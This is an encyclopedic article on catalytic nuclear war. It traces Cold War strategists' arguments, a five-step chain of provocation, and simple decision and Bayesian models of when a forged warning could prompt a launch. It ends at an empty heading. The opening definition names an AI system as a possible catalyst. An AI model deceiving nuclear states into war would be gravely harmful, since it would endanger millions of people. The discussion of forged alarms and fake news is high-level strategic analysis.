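# Catalytic nuclear war: how a third party might provoke nuclear powers into fighting each other

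## What a catalytic nuclear war is

A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately provokes. The third party is the catalyst, and the two powers are the target pair. A catalyst can be a state, an armed group, one person or, in some recent assessments, an AI system. The catalyst usually hides its role, attacking one of the pair or faking signs of an attack so that the victim blames its rival.

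The American strategist Herman Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, gave an example that still covers most of the problem. Missiles from Polaris-type submarines, which the US Navy had only recently begun to send to sea, destroy two of a country's cities, and the country must decide how to react. Kahn presumed that nobody could tell which of several nations had fired. An obvious suspect would make matters worse, because a third power can attack more safely when somebody else is likely to be blamed. He added that private groups could try the same thing with suitcase bombs. Kahn was forecasting a world in which many states had nuclear weapons, and he thought the existing order might last thirty or forty years before it broke down. Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than he feared, to nine states so far.

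The name comes from chemistry. Hayes (2018) explains in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being destroyed in it, and that a tiny amount is often enough. In the version that worried American strategists in the 1950s, a small nuclear state would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, come out of it the least damaged, and so gain in relative power. A chemical catalyst works only on substances that could react anyway, and most catalytic scenarios likewise need two powers that already fear each other. Hayes doubts that a terrorist group would survive as a catalyst does, since states would almost certainly find and destroy it, so he prefers to call such a group's attack a trigger. It is therefore best to leave survival out of the definition and require only that somebody outside the pair meant to start the fight.

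Official usage has been narrower. *Joint Pub 1-02* (1998), the US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, defines a "catalytic attack" as one by which a third power, working "through the disguised machinations" of its own agents or forces, means to set major powers fighting each other. Its entry for "catalytic war" reads "Not to be used" and refers readers to "catalytic attack". Writers outside the Pentagon have used "catalytic war" freely. Kobe (1962) used it in the title of *A theory of catalytic war*, and an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point extends the term to include nonstate actors.

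The word "catalytic" also has a different modern use. The political scientist Vipin Narang says a weak nuclear state has a "catalytic posture" when it intends its arsenal to draw in a powerful patron for protection, rather than to trick two other powers into a war. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on nuclear policy, lists South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as states that began this way. In Narang's theory, according to a review from the Arms Control Association, a state picks this posture when it believes a reliable patron is available.

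### Other ways into a war

Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* distinguishes catalytic escalation from deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. The RAND study *Dangerous Thresholds* gives a historical case of each of the other three.

In deliberate escalation, the simplest kind, a government raises the level of violence because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy. Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the actor fails to foresee its effect on the other side. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove north into North Korea after American leaders had dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and two more years of war followed. In accidental escalation, nobody in charge intended the act.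 German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

An accidental nuclear war is one caused by a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorized act. Older writing uses these terms more loosely. Kahn puts unauthorized behaviour and lax discipline under "inadvertent war", and Hayes uses that phrase for almost every unplanned path to nuclear use.

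A catalytic nuclear war differs from an accidental one in its cause, but an officer looking at a report of incoming missiles may have no way to know whether a faulty component or a saboteur produced it. False alarms caused by faults are therefore also evidence about catalytic war, because they show how people behave once a convincing report has arrived. They are imperfect evidence because faults happen at random, while a catalyst can wait until tensions are high.

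A false-flag operation, meaning an act disguised so that someone else gets the blame, is catalytic only if the deceiver is a third party. Kahn also worried that a large power might fake a nuclear missile launch by a small one, then use the incident as an excuse to disarm the small power by force. That would not be catalytic, because the deceiver is one of the two sides in the fight.

### Warning, command and the pressure to shoot first

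Whether a deception could work depends on how nuclear states learn of an attack and how they are prepared to respond. The example here is the American system, because more is publicly known about it than about any other.

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and communications through which leaders receive warning, decide and give orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the demand on it as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict because a system that responds quickly and surely to a real attack has less time and fewer checks to stop a mistaken response. A catalyst would try to exploit this weakness.

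Early-warning systems detect and assess missile attacks. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the process. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost as soon as a missile is launched. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres, where teams judge how confident they are that an attack is coming. Ground radars can detect the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the assessment draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. A fault in one kind of sensor should therefore not be enough to produce a convincing false alarm.

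The president may hear of the launch within minutes. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the law does not require him to consult anyone. An intercontinental missile takes less than half an hour to arrive, so he would have very little time to decide. He could order a launch on warning, which means firing when the only evidence of an attack is sensor data. Knight-Boyle points out that he could do this even before data from the ground radars arrived. He could also wait to see whether any missiles landed.

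Waiting to confirm a warning is tolerable only for a state with a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. The usual example is missile submarines, which are hard for an attacker to find. A state that lacks such a force, or doubts its own, has to worry that its weapons will be destroyed before it can confirm the warning. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes the resulting "use-or-lose" pressure on new nuclear powers, but an established power could face it too. The study recounts a warning by the political scientist Barry Posen in the 1980s that a conventional war in Europe might put Moscow in this position. NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines in the course of ordinary fighting. As they lost both their ability to detect an attack and their reserve weapons, Soviet leaders might use nuclear weapons because they feared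 an American first strike.

Preemption means striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions*, a course glossary, distinguishes it from preventive war, which aims to stop an attack that might come later but is not imminent. It calls a situation "crisis stable" when neither side has much incentive to attack first. Kahn thought a world of many nuclear powers would be unstable in this sense. He observed that few people want to be either executioner or victim, but most would choose to be the executioner. A catalyst that could make each side think this way would need to fake only the preparations for an attack, not the attack itself.

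Other nuclear states' arrangements differ from the American ones. Hayes says that China mixes nuclear and conventional communications in one system, and that North Korea's system is probably simple, poorly funded and built around its leader. A trick that failed against one pair of states might therefore work against another.

### The five links

Lin gives the bare pattern of a catalytic provocation. Party C does something to Party A that seems to come from Party B. A hits back at B, and B, which has done nothing, believes that A has attacked it without cause. For this to end in nuclear war, five things have to happen in order:

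1. The catalyst produces an attack, a signal or a message.
2. The target takes it as real.
3. The target blames its rival.
4. The target's leaders decide to use nuclear weapons, or take steps that lead there.
5. The rival answers in kind before anyone finds the error.

The catalyst fails if any link breaks. If each of the five links had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the catalyst would succeed about once in 32 attempts. If each had a four-in-five chance, it would succeed about one time in three. Nobody knows the real figures, but timing matters because a severe crisis can strengthen several links at once. Officials who expect an attack are more ready to believe a report of one, to blame the enemy they were already watching, and to act early. The Modern War Institute article similarly argues that leaders in a crisis will tend to assume the worst of each other and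 be less careful about establishing who was responsible.

The third link depends on attribution, which means finding out who was responsible for an attack or a signal. Lin, writing about computer attacks, considers attribution virtually impossible when most or all of these conditions hold: the techniques are unfamiliar, the intruder leaves no clues and keeps perfect secrecy, the motive is unknown, and the victim must respond before investigating thoroughly. He thinks this combination is rare, and says attribution is less hopeless than people often claim because investigators can use all kinds of intelligence as well as technical traces.

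His account of how attribution goes wrong is more worrying. A government short of hard evidence relies on what it already believes about the rival. It then easily finds evidence that seems to confirm the rival's guilt, whether or not the rival did anything. If the rival is technically advanced, even a lack of fingerprints looks like a sign of its skill. Kahn's obvious suspect would be judged the same way. The catalyst does not have to frame the rival very well if the victim is already inclined to blame it.

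Unlike the others, the fourth link is a choice. Even if a false signal is believed and blamed on the wrong country, it starts a war only if someone decides to act on it. This point was central to the economist Thomas Schelling's argument in 1960.

### Three routes

In the literature, the third party starts the chain of events with a real explosion, a forged warning, or a forged message or news event. Each method relies most on different steps in the chain.

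Kahn's submarine attack and a terrorist nuclear bombing of a city both involve a real, anonymous explosion. The catalyst needs a nuclear weapon, which rules out almost everybody. Nobody will doubt that the explosion happened, so the outcome depends on whom the attacked government blames and how patient it is. A government whose second-strike force is intact can spend days investigating before it responds. If it finds the true culprit, that culprit faces retaliation from the nuclear power it attacked, which is why Hayes considers a catalytic strike by a nuclear-armed state highly irrational.

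A catalyst could forge a warning of attack without having a bomb, by making a state's own sensors or command centres show an attack that does not exist. This is difficult because the catalyst must get into a guarded system and the false warning must then pass the system's checks. According to the Modern War Institute article, this is probably beyond less sophisticated nonstate groups, though new technology should make it easier. The deception also lasts only until the predicted time of impact passes without an explosion, so a forged missile attack is dangerous mainly to a state that might launch on warning rather than wait.

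Forged messages and news events are the cheapest method of all, and one has already drawn a nuclear threat from a government minister. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story was false, as the Israeli defence ministry said. Asif had believed the report and blamed Israel, which completed the belief and blame links of the five, but the episode stopped well short of any decision to use force. Forged messages cannot show missiles in the air, so they would most likely cause a nuclear war by leading one side to strike preemptively. The Modern War Institute article describes a scenario with false satellite images of one side's mobile launchers on the move and a fake video of its commanders planning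 a first strike. It also suggests that a third party could deceive both countries at once, so that each blames the other.

No catalytic nuclear war has occurred, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from strategists' reasoning, formal models, government documents, and real incidents in which outsiders pushed nuclear rivals towards conflict. It also comes from studies of warning systems, war games and experiments that present people with doubtful signals, and recent assessments of what AI could add to the risk.

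## What the Cold War strategists argued

In the late 1950s three countries had nuclear weapons, France was about to become the fourth, and strategists expected more to follow. They called the resulting worries the "Nth-country problem", where N was the eventual number of nuclear states. One of these worries was catalytic war. If only two countries have nuclear weapons and an unexplained nuclear explosion occurs in one, the other is the obvious suspect. Each additional nuclear state is another suspect, and its government might want the others to fight.

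Much of the thinking came from RAND, a research corporation in California that worked largely for the US Air Force, and from Princeton, where the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns devoted a 1959 paper to the subject, "The Rationale of Catalytic War". Most writers gave it much less attention. Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961) that discussions of deterrence concentrated on a deliberate strike by one superpower on the other and treated accidental and catalytic war as "afterthoughts". He thought that a small war growing into a large one was by far the most important danger, and he did not want more attention for catalytic war either.

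### The Nth country

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), one of RAND's best-known papers, listed several kinds of accident that could lead to war. Equipment might fail, as it had that year in two accidents involving B-47 bombers. An individual, perhaps quite a junior one, might behave abnormally. Or a government might misjudge its enemy's intentions or misread an ambiguous signal, a risk that increased as nuclear weapons spread. Each new nuclear state, or Nth country, would calculate its own national interest, and might see a cause for all-out war that Washington would consider quite inadequate. Such a state could draw larger powers into a war without plotting to do so or deceiving anyone.

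Wohlstetter also doubted that a small arsenal would protect its owner, because minor powers have less money for a second-strike force and usually sit closer to the enemy. He was writing about America's European allies, but the same reasoning applies to a catalyst: a small nuclear state caught trying to start a war between two larger powers would have little ability to deter them.

In "The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards", Kahn (1960) listed five ways in which a nuclear war might start, roughly from most to least likely: accident, a game of chicken in which neither side gives way, deliberate calculation, escalation from a smaller conflict, and catalytic war. Even accidental war seemed improbable to him. He said it would be hard to convince him that the chance was more than one in ten a year, although he thought that one in a hundred would still be too high to live with indefinitely.

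Kahn thought the catalyst was much more likely to be a desperate country with a problem that only a bigger war could solve than, as in the familiar scenario, a country ranked third, fourth or fifth that wanted to move up by eliminating the top two. India, losing a war to China, might try by any available means to bring about an American strike on China and Russia. China, hard pressed over Taiwan, might tell the Russians that it was going to attack the United States the next day and that they might as well join in, because the Americans would hit them anyway. China would act openly, relying on the Soviet leaders' fear that the United States would not distinguish between the two countries.

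Kahn conceded that both stories were somewhat implausible as he had told them. He also suggested broadening the definition to cover any use of military or diplomatic power that embroils larger nations, which would make the First World War a catalytic war set off by Serbia and Austria. That definition is too broad, since it would include many small allies that merely asked for help. The desperate country is the more useful idea because it expects to lose if it does nothing, whereas an ambitious state can do nothing and keep what it has.

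### Why an hour seemed to matter

Fear of any sudden nuclear war, catalytic or not, rested on the belief that whoever struck first would come out far better. In 1960 this belief had some basis. Kahn noted that the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, had about fifty home bases. If the Soviet Union secretly acquired 300 missiles, it could aim six at each base. If each missile had an even chance of working, a base would have one chance in 64 of surviving. Kahn put the chance of destroying all fifty at better than even. It is actually a little under one half, but that hardly affects his argument that Soviet leaders might come to see attacking while they had the chance as the cautious course.

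Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, described deterrence as a comparison of risks. In one of their examples, Soviet leaders expect American retaliation to kill ten million of their people if they attack. But they also think the United States is very likely about to strike first, which might kill 150 million. In that case, the prospect of losing ten million might not deter them from attacking.

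A simple calculation with these figures shows what a catalyst would have to achieve. Suppose that a country will certainly lose ten million people to retaliation if it strikes first, and that if it waits it will lose 150 million if the feared attack comes and none if it does not. Striking first then leads to fewer expected deaths once the chance of an attack exceeds one in fifteen. The catalyst would only need to convince the country's leaders that there was a seven per cent chance of an attack, not that one was under way. If retaliation would kill a hundred million instead of ten, the threshold rises to two in three. Leaders do not decide this way, and Wohlstetter and Rowen did not do this calculation, but Wohlstetter and Rowen's advice is consistent with the result. They observed that governments had often made momentous decisions about war in haste and on false information, and they wanted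 retaliation to be so large and so certain that nobody could overlook it even then.

Kahn imagined an accident in which an American submarine fires missiles at the United States by mistake. The Soviet government sees nuclear explosions in America, does not know who caused them, and may decide that it is too dangerous to wait and find out whether Washington will blame Moscow. The submarine's captain may meanwhile have told Washington what happened. But American leaders cannot be sure what Moscow has seen, and they too may feel safer striking at once than taking time to explain. An unknown attacker could start a war in the same way. The victim's rival might strike because it expects to be blamed, even if the victim does not blame it, so a catalyst might succeed without framing anybody.

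### Schelling's answer

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) began with novels because he thought novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war would start. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia. Schelling thought this plot might be too easy. Anyone can imagine an accident or a piece of mischief, but tracing the steps from there to a war is harder.

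Novels about accidental nuclear war tended to skip the decision to fight. Thomas Schelling wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He argued that governments should therefore try both to prevent accidents and to influence what a frightened leader on the other side will choose after one.

That leader is weighing a war he starts now against a worse one he thinks the enemy may be about to start, rather than against peace. The prospect of retaliation still gives him a reason to hold back, but the enemy's ability to strike first makes waiting look more dangerous. Schelling concluded that a government had to make sure its rival never saw striking first as the cautious choice.

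Schelling found it hard to see how an accident, a false alarm or mischief could lead anyone into full-scale war unless starting it brought an enormous advantage. If a country gains nothing by striking an hour before its enemy, and loses nothing by striking an hour after, it can wait for better evidence. If the hour does matter, each side is under pressure to act and knows that the other is too, which is a further reason to hurry. In the calculation above, the country's losses were fifteen times greater if it waited and was attacked than if it struck first. If the two losses were equal, it would have no reason to strike first unless an attack was certain.

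A second-strike force removes the need to hurry, and Schelling suggested building one from buried missiles, mobile missiles, missile submarines and bombers kept in the air. The rival solution was better warning, since a force that can take off within fifteen minutes of an alarm will also escape destruction. But relying on warning forces the leader to choose, every time the alarm sounds, between launching and perhaps losing the force. Survivable weapons spare him that choice and also calm the enemy, who knows that he can safely wait.

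Schelling accepted that some weapons might have more accidents, as critics alleged of bombers on constant airborne patrol. But he argued that a force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war, because a country with part of its force safely in the air has less need to react when something goes wrong. He also doubted that having fewer weapons would always help, because a small, exposed force makes both its owner and the enemy nervous.

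Schelling wanted the rivals to use the time gained in this way to reassure each other, and he specifically mentioned mischief by a third party. After such an event Washington and Moscow might be unable to establish what had happened, but each could still check that the other was not treating it as the start of a war. This is much easier than identifying the catalyst. Each government would only have to tell the other that something odd had occurred, ask it not to act for a while, and perhaps invite observers to see that no attack was being prepared. In 1960 the two capitals did not yet have a direct line for such messages.

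Schelling also argued that if both sides had gone on high alert, neither would want to stand down first in the aftermath, because doing so would leave it open to attack by the other. False alarms are more likely on high alert, and people take them more seriously. A third party's failed attempt to provoke a war might therefore leave the two sides more vulnerable to a second attempt.

Schelling explained what would make a third party's mischief harmless, but he did not say that the United States and the Soviet Union had already met those conditions. A third party able to choose its targets would look for a pair of nuclear powers that had not met them.

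### Why the plot looked unworkable

Kahn gave two reasons for doubting that an ambitious third power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He could hardly believe that a government would decide on and carry out a plan so risky to itself. More important, in his view, the two countries would probably adopt slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before an all-out war could begin. He still thought a third party might succeed if it tried hard enough and had a large enough capability.

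The catalyst would risk retaliation from the victim, and the victim's rival might well join in. It also could not control what happened after the first bomb exploded. The two powers might stop after a limited exchange, or one might win outright and dominate the world, which would leave the catalyst worse off than before. Even if the plan succeeded completely, the catalyst would suffer fallout and lose most of its trade. In 1960 the obvious candidates for third, fourth and fifth place among the world's powers, Britain, France and China, were each allied to one of the two superpowers, so they could expect to be targets in a war they started.

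A government launching a surprise nuclear attack would try to destroy its enemy's bombers and missiles. A catalyst with only a handful of weapons could not imitate an attack on that scale. It could destroy a city or two, but the victim's forces would remain intact, and the victim would have every reason to wonder why the Soviet Union, say, would do something so foolish. Kahn thought an attack by a single aircraft was very unlikely to start a war.

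Brodie (1965) made this point more generally in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, a RAND study for the Air Force. He assumed that governments can usually tell an accidental outbreak of fighting from a deliberate attack, and called the assumption "entirely reasonable". An enemy's intentions show in the scale and character of his preparations, and even more in the size of the attack, so a major aggression looks very different from a probe. Brodie argued that a small clash would grow quickly into a large war only if both governments had an almost limitless concern with saving face, forces that answered each blow automatically, or both. He doubted that these tendencies would prevail, since governments keep in touch with their officers and usually see the risks.

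Brodie believed that by then the superpowers had largely met Schelling's condition. Both sides had been burying, hiding and moving their missiles, most visibly the Americans, and the advantage of striking first had shrunk drastically. He quoted Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, who had told Congress in 1963 that the United States could not build a force that would destroy enough of the growing Soviet arsenal to prevent severe damage in return. Brodie had little patience with planners who based policy on far-fetched scenarios, some of which were "conceivable only because someone has conceived of them".

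This is good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about plots. Brodie was discussing clashes between Soviet and Western forces, mostly in Europe, where each side could watch the other's armies. A third party trying to provoke a war may deliberately make an incident look like an attack. His test of scale works well for a lone bomb but much less well for a false warning, which can show a large attack when no missile has been launched. He also made an important exception for short-range nuclear forces, especially aircraft, which were still so vulnerable that each side had a strong incentive to use its own first. The same could be true of two regional powers with small, exposed arsenals. Brodie's aim in the study was to show that the United States could use nuclear weapons on a battlefield without setting off an uncontrolled war, and a low estimate of accidental escalation suited that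 case.

In his discussion of accidents, Kahn had already described how a small incident could lead to war. A careful commander who receives an ambiguous warning takes a precaution, such as sending up his bombers, rather than attacking. The other side sees the bombers, thinks they are aggressive and takes a precaution of its own, which seems to confirm the original warning. This can go on until neither side is able to stop. Kahn quoted the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev, who described a similar situation to the UN Security Council in 1958, in which two fleets of nuclear bombers, each launched because of a false alarm, see each other over the Arctic and conclude that the attack is real. A catalyst would need only a small incident to start such a sequence, because the two powers' reactions to each other would escalate it.

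Kahn, however, expected leaders who were consciously in control of events to hold back from launching a nuclear attack, even at some risk to themselves. He still wanted governments to reinforce this natural caution with explicit measures to help them communicate and make it safe to wait.

### Rowen and the view from 1985

Henry Rowen, who had written about comparative risks with Wohlstetter in 1959, returned to the subject in "Catalytic Nuclear War," a chapter in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), a Harvard study of how a nuclear war might begin. According to a brief summary in The New York Review of Books, Rowen considered two routes. The superpowers might be drawn in because they backed opposite sides in a third country's dispute, or a terrorist organization might provoke them. He thought neither was very likely, and he believed the superpowers clearly shared interests.

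Both routes differ from the older scenario of a rising power that wants to move up two places. The quarrel in a third country is closer to Kahn's desperate nation, and it involves no secret to discover. It counts as catalytic only if the third country means to pull the superpowers in. If their own commitments draw them in without that intent, it is ordinary escalation, the danger Pool had put first.

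Common interest is a better safeguard in calm times than in a crisis, when each side may doubt that the other still sees things that way. *Hawks, Doves And Owls*, a review for *Peace Magazine* (Mann, 1987), reports a related argument by Paul Bracken of Yale elsewhere in the same book. Bracken thought that better controls and safeguards had reduced the chance of a purely accidental nuclear war almost to zero since the 1950s, but that the chance of a panicked first strike in a crisis had been rising since the mid-1970s. Such a showdown would need an "external political shock" to set it off. A catalyst would try to provide that shock, though Bracken was not writing about catalysts.

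By 1985 there was some evidence that the Soviet Union had partly built the slow-reacting systems Kahn had hoped for. The New York Review of Books, citing Stephen Meyer's chapter, reports that the Soviet Union kept no strategic bombers on alert and had only a fairly small share of its submarine missiles ready at any time. This lowered the risk of a hasty response on an ordinary day. It was less reassuring in a crisis, because bombers on the ground and submarines in port are easy targets, and Meyer found that Soviet leaders still feared a surprise attack.

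Some observers thought the American side was worse. The same review discusses *The Button*, a book by the journalist Daniel Ford about the American command system. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told Ford that the system was so vulnerable to a first strike that American forces were "primed to go—massively". If he was right, survivable missiles had not removed the pressure to launch quickly, because a submarine is of no use for retaliation if nobody is left to give it an order. Wohlstetter and Rowen had made this point in 1959, when they urged the Air Force to protect its decision centres and communications as well as its weapons. The reviewer thought the Harvard study had overlooked such problems or not treated them in enough depth.

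### When the catalyst is not a state

Kahn's 1960 essay appeared in a special issue of *Daedalus* on arms control. Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the issue's contributors drew on a tradition that treats states as the main actors in world affairs. The strength of several objections to the idea of catalytic war depends on that assumption.

The threat of retaliation is likely to deter a small group less than a government, because a government has cities, an army and a population to lose, while the group may have only its members' lives. Kahn saw the problem by 1962. He wrote that if nuclear weapons were sold commercially and their price fell to $100,000 or so, almost any dedicated middle-class fanatic in a rich country could save up a good part of the cost. No such market has appeared, but his point about motive does not depend on one. Even a state has less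 to fear from retaliation if its plot succeeds, because the victim may then be unable to punish anyone. The threat is strongest if the plot fails and the victim has time to investigate.

The danger of suffering in the resulting war deters anyone who wants to live in the world afterwards, whether or not they hold territory, but not people who expect to die or who welcome the destruction. How much the lack of control over the war matters also depends on the instigator's aims. The ambitious third power needs both rivals ruined and itself more or less untouched, and has no good way to bring that about, while a group that only wants to do harm can be satisfied with almost any outcome. Kahn's desperate state falls between the two because it has a country to lose but thinks it is already losing it.

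The remaining objections apply whoever the catalyst is, because they concern the two target states. One or two explosions look nothing like a full surprise attack, whether a government or a gang arranged them. A state with secure forces can wait for better evidence, and two rivals who are talking can calm each other down without knowing who was responsible. These obstacles are, if anything, harder to overcome for a small group, which is likely to have fewer weapons than a government and to know less about how its targets will react. The catalysts with the least to lose have therefore generally been the least able to start a war. Forged warnings or messages weaken that pattern because they do not require a bomb.

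These obstacles can weaken over time. Brodie conceded that better missiles might one day cancel the protection of hardening, although he expected defenders to find new countermeasures. Two rivals that can safely wait in one decade may not be able to in the next, and some nuclear states have never had forces secure enough to let them wait.

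## Models of when a provocation would work

The strategists' doubts about catalytic war depended on two quantities that they mostly described in words: how much a government would lose by waiting, and how confident it would have to be of an attack before it stopped waiting. Some simple mathematics relates the two and shows why the same provocation might have little chance of working against one pair of nuclear powers but be dangerous with another. Kobe published a theory of catalytic war in *The Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1962, but formal work on how nuclear wars begin has remained rare. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists nine earlier attempts to model or estimate that probability, and Kobe's is not among them.

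### The cost of waiting

A leader hears that his country is under attack, or soon will be. He can launch or he can wait. Suppose that launching costs F, counted in deaths among his own people, whether or not the warning is true, because the rival will retaliate either way. Waiting costs nothing if the warning is false and S if it is true. If he believes that the warning is true with probability p, waiting has an expected cost of p × S. Launching looks better once p × S is greater than F, which is the same as

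p > F/S

Only the ratio matters. With the ten million and 150 million deaths in Wohlstetter and Rowen's example, the threshold is one in fifteen. Other ratios give very different answers:

| Cost of waiting if the attack is real | Belief at which launching looks better |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 × F | 91% |
| 2 × F | 50% |
| 10 × F | 10% |
| 100 × F | 1% |

A country with a secure second-strike force belongs near the top of the table, because a war would hurt it about as much whoever struck first. A catalyst would have to give its leader something close to proof that an attack was coming. If S is no greater than F, even certainty of an attack gives the leader no reason to strike first, as Schelling argued. If a country's weapons are easy to destroy, S might be ten times F, and the catalyst would only have to persuade its leader that there was a one-in-ten chance of an attack.

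Each country in the target pair has its own threshold, and the catalyst needs to push only one of them past it. The thresholds also depend on the rival's weapons. Suppose two countries would each lose 50 million people by launching first and 100 million by waiting for a real attack, so both have a threshold of one half. One of them then builds missiles that could destroy half of the other's arsenal. It now expects to lose 25 million people if it launches first, so its threshold falls to a quarter. The other country would now lose more by waiting, so its threshold falls too, and both countries become easier to provoke.

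The rule's weakest assumption is that launching does the same harm whether or not the warning is true. Launching on a false alarm starts a war. If the alarm is true, the rival's missiles are already in the air, and launching saves the country's own missiles but not many of its people. Suppose that launching on a false alarm leads to 100 million deaths, and that a real attack kills 150 million if the leader launches and 160 million if he waits. Launching then saves only 10 million lives if the alarm is true, so he should be at least 91 per cent sure that it is before he launches. The simple rule, with 100 million deaths from launching and 160 million from waiting, would have set the threshold at 63 per cent.

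The simple rule therefore fits preemption better than launch on warning, because a preemptive strike might weaken the coming attack. A leader who would launch on a doubtful warning must care a great deal about being able to retaliate, or expect to lose control of his forces if he waits.

The rule also leaves out the options that fall between launching and doing nothing. A leader can send up bombers, move to a bunker or telephone the rival leader. Some of these steps give the leader more time, but others could start the spiral of precautions that Kahn described. Some leaders might also refuse to kill millions of people on the basis of a probability, whatever the values of F and S.

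Baum and colleagues allow for such differences with a looser version of the same idea. A state has an inclination to launch a nuclear attack, which rises with tension and false alarms, and it attacks if that inclination crosses a threshold. The threshold depends on who is in office, how strong the norm against nuclear use is, and what other weapons are available. Outsiders know neither quantity, so they can only discuss the chance that the inclination exceeds the threshold. This is more realistic than F/S, but nobody can measure an inclination. A catalyst works by raising the inclination. It has little influence over the threshold, though it could perhaps wait for a more hawkish government.

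### What an alarm does to belief

Before an alarm sounds, a leader already has some idea of how likely an attack is, which statisticians call a prior. The alarm should change that estimate by an amount that depends on how reliable the alarm is. Bayes' rule gives the updated estimate, p.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real warning system. Each sensor has a 0.95 probability of detecting a real attack and a 0.001 probability of raising an alarm when there is no attack. An alarm is therefore 950 times as likely during an attack as it is otherwise.

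Now suppose that the prior probability of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million. In ten million such occasions, there would be ten real attacks, of which the sensor would detect nine or ten, and about 10,000 false alarms. Someone who knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the chance of an attack at about 0.1 per cent. If a second sensor has errors independent of the first's, both will sound in about nine of the real attacks and only about ten of the other cases, so the chance of an attack when both sound is 47 per cent.

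In a crisis, the leader might think there was a one per cent chance of attack before any alarm sounded. A single alarm then raises his estimate to 91 per cent. The sensor is no more reliable than it was on the quiet day, but his estimate before the alarm was 10,000 times higher.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) compares intelligence about an enemy's intentions to a Bayesian prior. It quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that during the Cold War NORAD, the North American command that assesses missile warnings, in effect gave such intelligence the same weight as data from satellites or ground radars. Positive signs from any two of the three justified a high-confidence report of an attack. Blair worried that high tension could combine with one false alarm to convince NORAD that a Soviet attack was under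 way.

### When somebody may have forged the alarm

Two sensors are much better than one in this example because both give a false alarm by chance on only one occasion in a million. But those odds would not apply to a forger who could fool both at once. Suppose that, when there is no attack, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody has forged both alarms. That is a hundred times the chance of a double fault, so most double false alarms would now be forgeries.

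| What the leader sees | Belief in peacetime (prior of one in a million) | Belief in a crisis (prior of 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, no possibility of forgery | 47% | 99.99% |
| Two alarms, 1 in 10,000 chance of forgery | 0.9% | 99% |
| Two alarms, 1 in 100 chance of forgery | 0.009% | 48% |

In peacetime, a slight suspicion of forgery makes the double alarm unconvincing. Belief drops from 47 per cent to 0.9 per cent, below the ten per cent threshold of a country with S equal to ten times F. In the crisis, the same suspicion lowers belief only from 99.99 to 99 per cent, which is still above almost any threshold in the earlier table.

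This is because once forgery is the main cause of double false alarms, the leader is comparing the prior probability of an attack with that of a forgery. On the quiet day a forgery is a hundred times more likely than an attack, while in the crisis it is a hundred times less likely. For the odds to be even in the crisis, he would have to put the chance of a forgery at about 1 in 110, almost as high as the chance of an attack.

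A sensible leader might become more suspicious of forgery as his fear of attack rises. He ought to, because a catalyst has most to gain by acting in a crisis, and the table's fixed 1 in 10,000 chance of forgery is too low for a dangerous week. If he puts the chances of attack and forgery at one per cent each, his belief that the attack is real after two alarms is about 48 per cent. This adjustment is much harder to make in a command centre with ten minutes left, when everyone's attention is on the rival. A leader this suspicious will also be just as unsure when the attack is real, so the approach suits only a country that can safely wait before responding.

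The silence of a third sensor, out of the forger's reach, does less to expose the trick than one would expect. In the crisis with a 1 in 10,000 chance of forgery, one silent sensor of the same quality as the others lowers belief in an attack from 99 to 82 per cent. Silence is weaker evidence than an alarm because these imaginary sensors miss one real attack in twenty but give false alarms only one time in a thousand. Adding two such sensors, both silent, would lower belief to 18 per cent.

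The example also treats errors as more independent than they really are, because real sensors may share software and the officers who read them share expectations. Nobody knows what prior a president would bring to an alarm, and he would probably not express it as a number. The one per cent used for a crisis might be ten times too high or too low. Whatever the exact figures, a catalyst gains a great deal by waiting for a crisis.

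### Estimates of the yearly risk

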